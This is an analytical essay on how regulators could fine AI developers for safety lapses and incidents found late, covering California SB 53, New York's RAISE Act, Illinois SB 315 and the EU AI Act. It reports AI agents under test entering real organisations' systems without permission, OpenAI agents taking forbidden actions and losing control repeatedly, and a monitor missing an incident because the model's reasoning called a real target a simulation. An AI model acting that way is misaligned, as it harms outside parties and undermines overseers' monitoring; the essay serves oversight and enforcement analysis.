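# Penalties and Remedies for AI Safety Violations Found Between Audits or Reported Late

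## Why safety lapses come to light late

Regulators can fine AI developers or issue orders against them for breaking safety rules, but they often learn of violations late. Developers change their models throughout the year, while outside checks happen once or twice a year and incident reports can arrive months after the event. By the time a regulator starts investigating, the developer may have replaced the model, and some of its staff may have known of the problem for weeks.

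### The parties and their checks

The developer, which in the cases below is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and decides how to test and release it. An outside auditor checks the developer's conduct, and a regulator can penalize the developer. Often there is also an injured third party, such as a company or public agency whose computers a model has entered. This party may have no dealings with the developer and may not know it has been harmed.

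Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit severe risks. Several laws make that document binding. A lapse is a failure to follow a safety rule or the developer's own binding framework, whether or not harm results.

An evaluation tests one model's capabilities or safeguards, usually before release. For example, it may test whether the model can help someone build a weapon and whether its filters prevent this. An audit checks whether the developer complies with its duties and its safety framework. A model can pass every evaluation while its developer breaks the framework, for instance by skipping a promised review. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside checks on AI developers still consisted largely of evaluations of particular models and safeguards,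 plus security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking compliance with the frameworks.

An incident report is the developer's notice to the authority that a certain kind of event has occurred. Laws call the most serious incidents "critical safety incidents", and each law defines the term differently. An incident is an event and a lapse is a breach of duty, and either can happen without the other.

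### Four dates

A regulator needs four dates to judge a late case. The occurrence date is the day the lapse began. The awareness date is the day the developer learned of the lapse or incident or, under some rules, should have known about it. The report date is the day the developer told the authority, and the repair date is the day the lapse ended.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every test in which a model can use outside tools, but an error switches off the monitoring for some of those tests.

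| 2 March | 11 May | 10 June | 24 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: monitoring stops for some tests | Awareness: an engineer notices | Report: the developer tells the authority | Repair: monitoring covers every test again |

Nobody at the company knew about the lapse during the 70 days from March to May, but a company that read its own logs might have found it within a week, and a "should have known" rule would move the awareness date back to match. For the next 30 days the developer knew but did not report the lapse, and that silence can be a separate violation. In the last 14 days the authority knew and the lapse continued, so the authority has to ask whether the developer repaired it quickly enough and whether an order should have come sooner. If the law counts each day as a separate violation, the size of the fine depends on the 114 days from occurrence to repair. The 100 days from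 occurrence to report use up part of the limitation period, the time within which the authority must act if it is to penalize the violation.

The dates need not fall in this order. A developer that replaces a faulty model with a sound one can end a lapse it never noticed. The awareness date can also be unclear, because it could be the day the developer first suspects a lapse or the day it finds one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, when a review turned up suspicious records, and identified the incidents the next day. The one-day difference hardly matters in that case, but in others the two dates are weeks apart.

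### The lags in 2026

For several incidents in 2026, enough dates are public to measure the delays. In each, a model under test entered a real organisation's systems without permission. In the Australian case, the organisation was Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The dates for that case come from government documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. Anthropic dated its own first three incidents and later added a fourth, which its July search had missed. Irregular, the security company that ran the tests involving Google's model, told Google about the breaches at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) dates the public confirmation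 to Friday 18 September.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer knew | Injured party or public told | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September (agency) | 54 days to awareness at most, then at least 29 to notice |
| Anthropic, three test incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July (injured parties), 30 July (public) | 12 to 16 weeks to awareness for the earliest, then 3 days to the injured parties and 6 to the public |
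| Anthropic, fourth test incident | January | August | September (public) | 6 to 8 months to awareness, then some weeks at most |
| Google, three companies in one series of tests | May | late July | 18 September (public) | 2 to 3 months to awareness, then about 7 weeks |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days in the Medicare case, from the access on 18 June to OpenAI's email on 10 September, but it uses the US date for the first and the Australian date for the second. The access came in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, so the gap is 83 days using Australian dates for both. TechRadar also puts the discovery at 11 August, whereas the tabled documents show only that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three businesses knew,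 but Xinhua gives no date for that notice.

A regulator could not assume that the dates in the fourth column are report dates. The report date is the day the authority learns of the incident, and Anthropic's July post gives dates for its notices to the injured companies and to the public but mentions no notice to an authority. Services Australia is a public body, but it does not regulate AI. The dates also do not show whether any of these incidents was also a lapse, because that depends on the law and the framework in force at the time.

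### Where the time goes

Part of the delay comes from the time between audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three come out between yearly audits, along with smaller changes to models and their filters. They rate findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to go out of date, because new models and new ways around the safeguards keep appearing. Findings about access controls and logging stay accurate longer, and findings about who has authority over which decisions inside the company stay accurate longest.

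Simple arithmetic shows how long a lapse can wait. Assume that lapses begin at random moments and last until an audit finds them, and that audits come every T months. If an audit never misses, the average wait is T/2, which is six months with yearly audits and three with half-yearly ones. If each audit catches a given lapse only with probability p, the average wait becomes

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

If audits are yearly and each has a 50% chance of catching an ongoing lapse, the lapse goes undetected for 18 months on average. That is enough time for about five major releases at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite. A lapse that ends before the audit is even harder to find, because auditors can find it only through records.

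More frequent audits would not have caught everything in the table. All of these incidents happened in tests inside the developers' own programmes, and Gomez and colleagues observe that outside checks barely reach the internal use of models before release. A review can also miss early warning signs if it covers too short a period. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although by OpenAI's own account the first warning signs date from late May. Anthropic has given METR wider terms for its review of the four test incidents, including records from outside the period in which they occurred.

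Evidence of a model's misconduct can also go unnoticed in a developer's own logs for months because nobody reads them. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular had noticed the error in the test set-up, and the two harmed companies that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing either. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have read their records more thoroughly.

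In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs that the first scan had missed, including the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which a first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million for closer reading. It found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring to the extent that automatic reading is reliable, but Anthropic gives a reason for some doubt. In its tests, one type of new monitor would have missed an incident because the monitor's verdict followed the model's written reasoning, which wrongly described the real target as a simulation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

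The date a company became aware of a lapse is hard to fix when some staff have seen the behaviour but the people with the power to act on it have not grasped what it means. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents taking forbidden actions in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know how far the activity went. If a team's knowledge counts as the company's, the lag from awareness is about six weeks longer than if only the leaders' knowledge counts.

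Some developers know about a lapse but wait to disclose it. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not accept that explanation. Google saw no need to publish at all because Gemini's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped the model, Qazinform reports. It confirmed the incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had written about them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed four developers in late July of what it regarded as the same issue, and that the public heard from them one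 at a time over seven weeks, with Google last. Because the four companies learned of the same issue at roughly the same time, most of the difference in when they disclosed it must come from what each chose to do.

The Next Web makes the harsher charge that OpenAI kept quiet about a May breakout it already knew about while the July attack was in the news. The article leaves open whether the people investigating in July knew of the earlier case, so it proves less about OpenAI's intent than it suggests.

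Developers sometimes delay a report in good faith, to get the facts right. Anthropic told the injured companies within three days and the public within six, but its speed made the early account less accurate. The quick automatic search it relied on missed the January incident. It also described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models' conduct, then later withdrew much of that description, explaining that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. If a regulator wants the first report to be complete, that report will arrive later. But a developer can warn injured parties about an incident before it knows the cause, as Anthropic did.

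A developer does not control when a lapse comes to light if the injured party monitors its own systems well. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. But a regulator cannot count on injured parties to detect intrusions. The companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its systems from OpenAI's email.

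### The designer's dilemma

Sanctions for such cases have to influence both whether a developer looks for lapses and whether it reports them to the authority. Weak sanctions for late reports reward concealment, because a developer that knows of a lapse can wait and hope that nobody else finds it. If somebody does, the model may no longer be in use and the fine may be small.

A heavy fine on everything found late makes waiting riskier, but it can also make developers less willing to look. Suppose a lapse exists and the developer does not yet know of it. If it searches, finds the lapse and reports it, it pays the fine F and the cost of the search c. If it does not search, the authority finds the lapse anyway with probability q, and only then does the developer pay F. Not searching therefore saves it, on average,

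c + (1 − q)F.

Staying ignorant saves more money as the fine grows. With q = 0.2, it saves $800,000 plus the cost of the search when the fine is $1 million, and $8 million plus that cost when the fine is $10 million.

Searching for past lapses is also expensive. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes of records of past agent activity costs more than $500,000 a day. The review has already led OpenAI to notify over 100 organisations, any of which might complain to a regulator or sue.

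The formula leaves out developers' reasons to search: the damage an undiscovered lapse continues to do, claims by injured parties, and the loss of trust when an outsider finds the lapse first. These reasons are real, since Anthropic began to search when it faced no prospect of a fine for what it might find. But it began two days after a competitor's admission, when any developer could expect questions about its own tests and not knowing the answers had become riskier than the week before. No one has measured how the size of a fine affects developers' willingness to search. Still, a fine that is the same however the lapse comes to light clearly gives them a reason not to search. A designer who wants developers to search for lapses and report them has to make the fine depend on who found the lapse and what the developer did once it knew.

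## What current laws require and how much they can fine

Four laws let authorities fine frontier AI developers for safety lapses: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. None expressly lowers the fine for a developer that finds and reports its own lapse. All four require developers to report certain incidents, but the three state laws define those incidents so narrowly that they would probably not cover most of the 2026 cases. The federal FRONTIER bill is not yet law.

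### Three state laws on one template

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed a replacement for the state's original RAISE Act, with text close to California's, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three laws as versions of one template.

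Under that template, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains or starts to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

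The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer that promised to monitor every test with outside tools, as in the earlier example, breaks the law when the monitoring stops, while a competitor that promised to monitor such tests "where appropriate" might not. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which gives an enforcer slightly stronger grounds to challenge a vague framework.

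A developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For up to a month, the public version can therefore differ from the one the company follows. An investigator examining an old lapse needs the version that applied when the lapse occurred.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses of all three laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue would break the law by hiding an incident, but the attorney general could not fine it under these Acts.

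| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duty and fines only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
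| Reportable incident | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Act: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties. Code: also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline and trigger | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
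| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | None at fixed intervals |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
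| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026, or August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 |

### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish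 a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The Act details what the audit report must contain, but it does not require the auditor to establish when a deviation began, when the company learned of it or when it ended. In a late-reporting case, an attorney general could learn from the report that monitoring had failed and still have to work out those three dates.

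The Act also leaves unclear whether the auditor must check incident reports. The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which contains the framework and transparency duties, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. However, the part of the Act on federal rules that could substitute for it refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as if the Illinois audit already covered such reporting. An auditor could examine incident reporting indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Explicitly requiring the auditor to compare the developer's internal incident log with its reports to the state would remove the ambiguity.

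New York may follow Illinois. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), which went to committee on 29 July 2026, would require a yearly outside check of compliance with the framework and would let the attorney general fine a developer that skips it. Unlike the Illinois Act, the bill would require the verifier to compare the developer's public and official statements with the verifier's own findings.

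### How the definitions narrow the duty to report

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
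- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control only when it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless such harm followed. That might happen months later in another country, and the developer might never learn that the stolen model had played a part. The state would therefore not be warned when a warning is most useful.

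The thresholds for catastrophic risk are high too. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition of an incident leaves open whether the actual harm must reach these thresholds or whether smaller harm from the same kind of risk is enough.

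SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly. It also counts access to weights that causes property damage, although loss of control still requires death or injury. This affects which employees are protected, because the chapter covers those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards against a costly theft of weights can qualify for protection even though the company would have no duty to report the theft.

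Most of the 2026 incidents do not seem to require a report under these terms. No public account of them mentions death or bodily injury, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is that a model deceived its developer. Some models hack an outside company because they mistake the target for a simulation, but that mistake does not amount to deceiving the developer. OpenAI's agents, which took forbidden actions from late May, are a closer case, but whether they qualify depends on whether they deceived OpenAI or were just not monitored. Even if they did deceive OpenAI, an enforcer would have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

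None of the three laws requires a developer to report a lapse alone, either. If monitoring fails for 114 days and no incident follows, the developer has violated its framework but does not have to tell the state. The quarterly summaries that large developers must send to the authorities might mention the problem, but they cover assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, not breaches of the framework. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule for these summaries by giving written notice, while in New York the state's new AI office must agree to the change.

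The laws also do not require a developer to warn the injured party. Developers report to the state and, when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate public authority. The Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell Services Australia, but these deadlines do not govern that delay.

### What the deadlines would have meant

The laws that do require a report set different deadlines. OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August 2026. If the incident had been reportable, all the laws had been in force and each deadline had run from that day, reports would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois and by 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 29 days after the write-up.

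The example takes as given when each deadline starts, which is the hardest question. California counts from the day of "discovering" an incident but doesn't define the word. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline can start under the same test or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could argue that this second option lets it wait for its own conclusion, but that reading would leave the reasonable-belief test with almost no effect.

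The report forms do little to help an enforcer determine whether a report was late. Each state must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, but none of the laws requires the state to ask when the developer learned of it. An authority could receive a report of a January incident in September and be unable to tell whether the developer was eight months late or had found out the day before. Adding this date to the forms would take little effort. The required items are a minimum, so the authorities appear free to request more, and New York has expressly authorized its office to adopt further reporting rules.

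All three laws allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its report when it learns more. Anthropic voluntarily corrected its early account of its own incidents, but a less candid developer might leave an outdated explanation on file. The enforcer would then have to rely mainly on the ban on false statements, which might not apply if the explanation was reasonable when the developer gave it.

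### The European rules

The EU covers more models and more kinds of incident. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyber threats and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can involve a single death, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

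The Act does not translate undue delay into days. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign voluntarily, does so for its signatories:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

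The time limit runs from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. This staged approach suits incidents whose cause takes time to establish, because the developer can report first and check the facts afterwards. OpenAI, by contrast, did its checking before it told Australia.

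The Code also covers theft of model weights even if no one has been injured, and its category of serious cybersecurity breaches could include intrusions like those of 2026. An intrusion would still have to be serious enough, and the EU rules would have to apply to the model involved, which is less clear for a model still being tested.

Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically violate the Act. Signatories use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and missing a deadline weakens their case, but the Commission can fine only for what Article 101 lists. The list, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes infringements of the Act itself, failure to supply information or access to a model, and failure to comply with measures that the Commission requests under Article 93, which can go as far as restricting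 or recalling a model.

The European Union's maximum fines are much larger than the American ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. California can fine a company with $20 billion in revenue at most 0.005% of that revenue per violation.

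The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. That could help a developer whose lapse was hard to detect, but negligence also covers a developer that never read the logs containing the evidence. The state penalty clauses have no such requirement. As worded, they make a developer liable for not following its framework even if it did not know of the failure, and its knowledge mainly affects when an incident report is due.

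### Lapses found late

How long a violation lasts has little effect on the maximum fine under the state laws, because they cap the fine for each violation and do not count each day as a new one. If a developer stops monitoring for 114 days, that is most naturally read as one violation with a cap of $1 million, the same as if it had stopped for one day. None of the laws defines what counts as a single violation, so an attorney general might argue that each unmonitored test was a separate one, but this would raise the maximum only if a court agreed.

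New York and Illinois do use a per-day penalty for disclosure statements. Large developers must file one with their ownership and contact details, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. Legislators included a daily penalty for this filing duty but not in the clause on safety frameworks, which will make it harder for an attorney general to argue that the clause implies one. Even at the daily rate for filings, a lapse of 114 days would cost only $114,000.

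The maximum state fine rises when one late case contains several violations. Suppose that a developer breaks its framework, fails to report a critical safety incident that results, and then falsely states that it has complied. California's maximum is $3 million. New York and Illinois cap the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each "subsequent" one. If every violation after the first counts as subsequent, the maximum is $7 million. If the higher cap requires an earlier judgment against the developer, the maximum is $3 million. Neither text resolves this, and the question will come up often in late cases, because an investigation that begins months after the event is likely to find several lapses.

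The awareness date matters under the false-statement rule even where it does not matter under the framework rule. All three laws exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. In the earlier example, an engineer notices the failure on 11 May. If the company had announced in April that it was following its framework, it could plead good faith, though an enforcer might reply that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim because it had not looked at its logs. The same announcement on 20 May would be much harder to defend.

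Below the cap, the state laws base the fine on a single factor, the severity of the violation. That is broad enough for a court to consider how long a lapse lasted, what harm it caused and whether the company concealed it. But a company that finds an old lapse cannot know whether the attorney general will treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency or simply as evidence. New York lets developers argue that another person or factor was responsible for the alleged harm. A developer could argue this if a contractor had set up a test wrongly, but the argument concerns harm and does not obviously excuse a breach of the developer's own framework.

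Article 101 more explicitly requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a 114-day infringement should count for more than a one-day infringement. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice or in talks with the Commission. Neither factor is a credit for self-reporting. A developer might gain something by promising repairs after it is caught, but the Article does not specify any further benefit for coming forward earlier. The Article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but sets no daily rate.

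The three state Acts set no time limit for bringing a case, so each state's general law will have to supply one, along with the rule on when it begins. In the EU, the AI Act's recital on these fines, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, calls for "appropriate limitation periods". A Commission regulation now sets them for both issuing and collecting a fine, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes.

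Enforcers also need the evidence to still exist, but the state laws require developers to keep only some documents, not the most important ones. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, and in Illinois it must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years. These laws do not expressly require developers to keep the logs of test runs, where Anthropic found its old incidents, or to preserve replaced models for retesting. The Commission has stronger inspection powers. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft regulation allows it to demand source code, model weights and access to the systems that host a model. Such a demand helps with an old lapse only if the developer has kept the relevant version.

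### Enforcement to date

There can be little record of enforcement so far. New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone under their Acts yet, because both take effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still gave that date for New York as of 24 October 2026. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework starts a year after the Act takes effect, so there will be no findings from developers' yearly audits before 2028.

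California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026. An outsider has alleged that OpenAI broke its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but only the attorney general can bring a case for a penalty. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how actively the state uses the law, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the first public summary of them, which will omit names, is not due until 1 January 2027. The state could be receiving reports and resolving them by letter without the public knowing.

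The US Federal Trade Commission enforces none of the four regimes, but it could use its general power against deceptive business practices if a developer misled the public about its safety measures. Such a case would depend on what the company told people, so the agency would have a weak case against a developer that fell short on safety but said nothing publicly about it.

The EU AI Office's powers have only just begun. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start for new models and August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must communicate its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply, so a fine in the first few months would be surprising. The duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the power to fine began. The Commission can penalise a lapse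 that continued past August 2026, but a provider whose lapse ended in June 2026 can argue that no fine was available at the time.

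## Deciding when the violation happened and which model version it belongs to

The state laws cap the fine for each violation but don't define a violation, and a lapse found late may have outlasted the model it began with. An enforcer should therefore first identify the duty, then find the text of the safety framework that applied on the day of the lapse, then find the model versions affected, and only then count violations. An enforcer who starts with the model may drop a case because the developer has retired that model, even though the broken duty applied to the whole company.

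### From the duty to the count

The date of a violation depends on which duty the developer broke, so the duty has to be identified first. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the penalty clause of California's SB 53, which covers four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with the developer's own framework. A false statement happens on the day the developer makes it. A failure to report begins when the deadline passes. A breach of the framework can begin without anyone noticing, as when monitoring stopped on 2 March in the earlier example.

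If the duty comes from the framework, the enforcer must identify both the right document and the right version of it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. By her account, the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, while the document written for the law attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. An attorney general who judged an old lapse by the Responsible Scaling Policy would have to show that it was also a framework under SB 53. The state could argue that it was, because the law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could answer that the law binds a developer only to the document it publishes to comply, and no court has decided the question.

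Matching a violation to a model version can be just as hard. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to "Deep Think", a mode that gives its Gemini model more time to reason. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told her organisation, the watchdog group The Midas Project, that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from this that users had been running an unannounced model for seven days.

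Her inference is plausible but unproven, since extra reasoning time can raise a score even if the model is unchanged. An enforcer could settle this by comparing the weights that served users on 12 February with those of the two named models. Even if the weights were the same, Google's promise might still have applied, because it depended on performance, not the model's name.

Once the duty, the text and the model are clear, the count usually follows from the duty.

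| Duty broken | When the violation occurs | Versions affected | Most natural count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every test that uses outside tools | From the day monitoring stops until it resumes | Every version tested in that time | One, or one per day if the statute provides for it |
| Evaluate each new model before release | On the day of release | The version released | One per release |
| Report a critical safety incident on time | When the deadline passes | The version involved | One per incident |
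| Make no false statement about compliance | On the day of the statement | Any version the statement covers | One per statement, or one per person misled |

Counting one violation per version makes sense only when each release creates a new duty. Suppose two developers leave the same monitoring fault in place for a year, during which one releases twelve versions and the other releases two. If each version counted, the first would face six times as many violations for the same fault, even though some of its extra releases might have been safety fixes. But if a developer promised to evaluate each new model and skipped the evaluation twelve times, it committed twelve violations.

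California courts have long had to decide what counts as one violation when a statute doesn't say. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's supreme court counted one violation for each person misled, however many false statements that person was told. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court could treat those events as one violation arising from a faulty testing practice, as more than 80 violations, or as one violation for each outside organisation affected.

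### Completed and continuing violations

A completed violation is over once the developer has done the forbidden act or missed the required one, even if its effects last for years. A continuing violation recurs each day until the developer repairs it. A violation is continuing if the developer still owes the duty the next day, which often depends on a few words in the framework.

Fortune (2026), covering the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, paraphrased OpenAI's framework as committing the company not to release a high-risk model until safeguards are in place. A developer breaks that kind of promise on release day and can argue that the violation ended then. According to Gallagher, the framework xAI published in August 2025 instead bars the deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A model is deployed for as long as people can use it, so each further day of use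 arguably breaks this promise again.

A missed reporting deadline is harder to classify. The developer should still report after the deadline, which suggests a continuing violation. But the US Supreme Court declined to treat the breach of a comparable duty as continuing in *Toussie v. United States* (1970). Robert Toussie had failed to register for military service within days of his eighteenth birthday, and the government prosecuted him about eight years later. The Court held that he had committed the offence when the registration period ended, so the five-year limit had expired. It said an offence is continuing only if the statute's words require that reading or the nature of the offence shows that Congress must have intended it. Congress then changed the statute to allow later prosecutions. *Toussie* was a criminal case, and courts have been more flexible in civil ones. Even so, a drafter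 who wants late reporting to count as a continuing violation should write that into the law.

A per-day clause only partly settles when a violation happened. The July 2026 text of the federal *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) treats each day "during which a violation continues" as a separate violation, but it leaves open which violations continue. A developer that released a model without its promised evaluation could still argue that the violation lasted one day.

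The classification also determines how long an authority has to act. The monitoring failure from the earlier example illustrates this if we assume that it happened in 2026 and that a five-year limit runs from the violation.

| How the law treats the lapse | Last day to sue | What a suit filed on 1 May 2031 can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2031 | Nothing |
| One continuing violation until the repair on 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2031 | The whole lapse |
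| A separate violation each day | A different date for each day, the latest being 23 June 2031 | The last 54 of the 114 days |

Treating the whole lapse as one continuing violation favours the enforcer most, but developers can fairly object that a company could face a claim over a small fault that began ten years earlier, even if few of the people involved still work there. The daily approach limits that exposure to the most recent five years while still letting the authority act against an unrepaired fault. EU law often takes the continuing-violation approach. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission has five years to act from the day of the infringement, or from the day it ends if it continues or recurs.

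### When the limitation period starts

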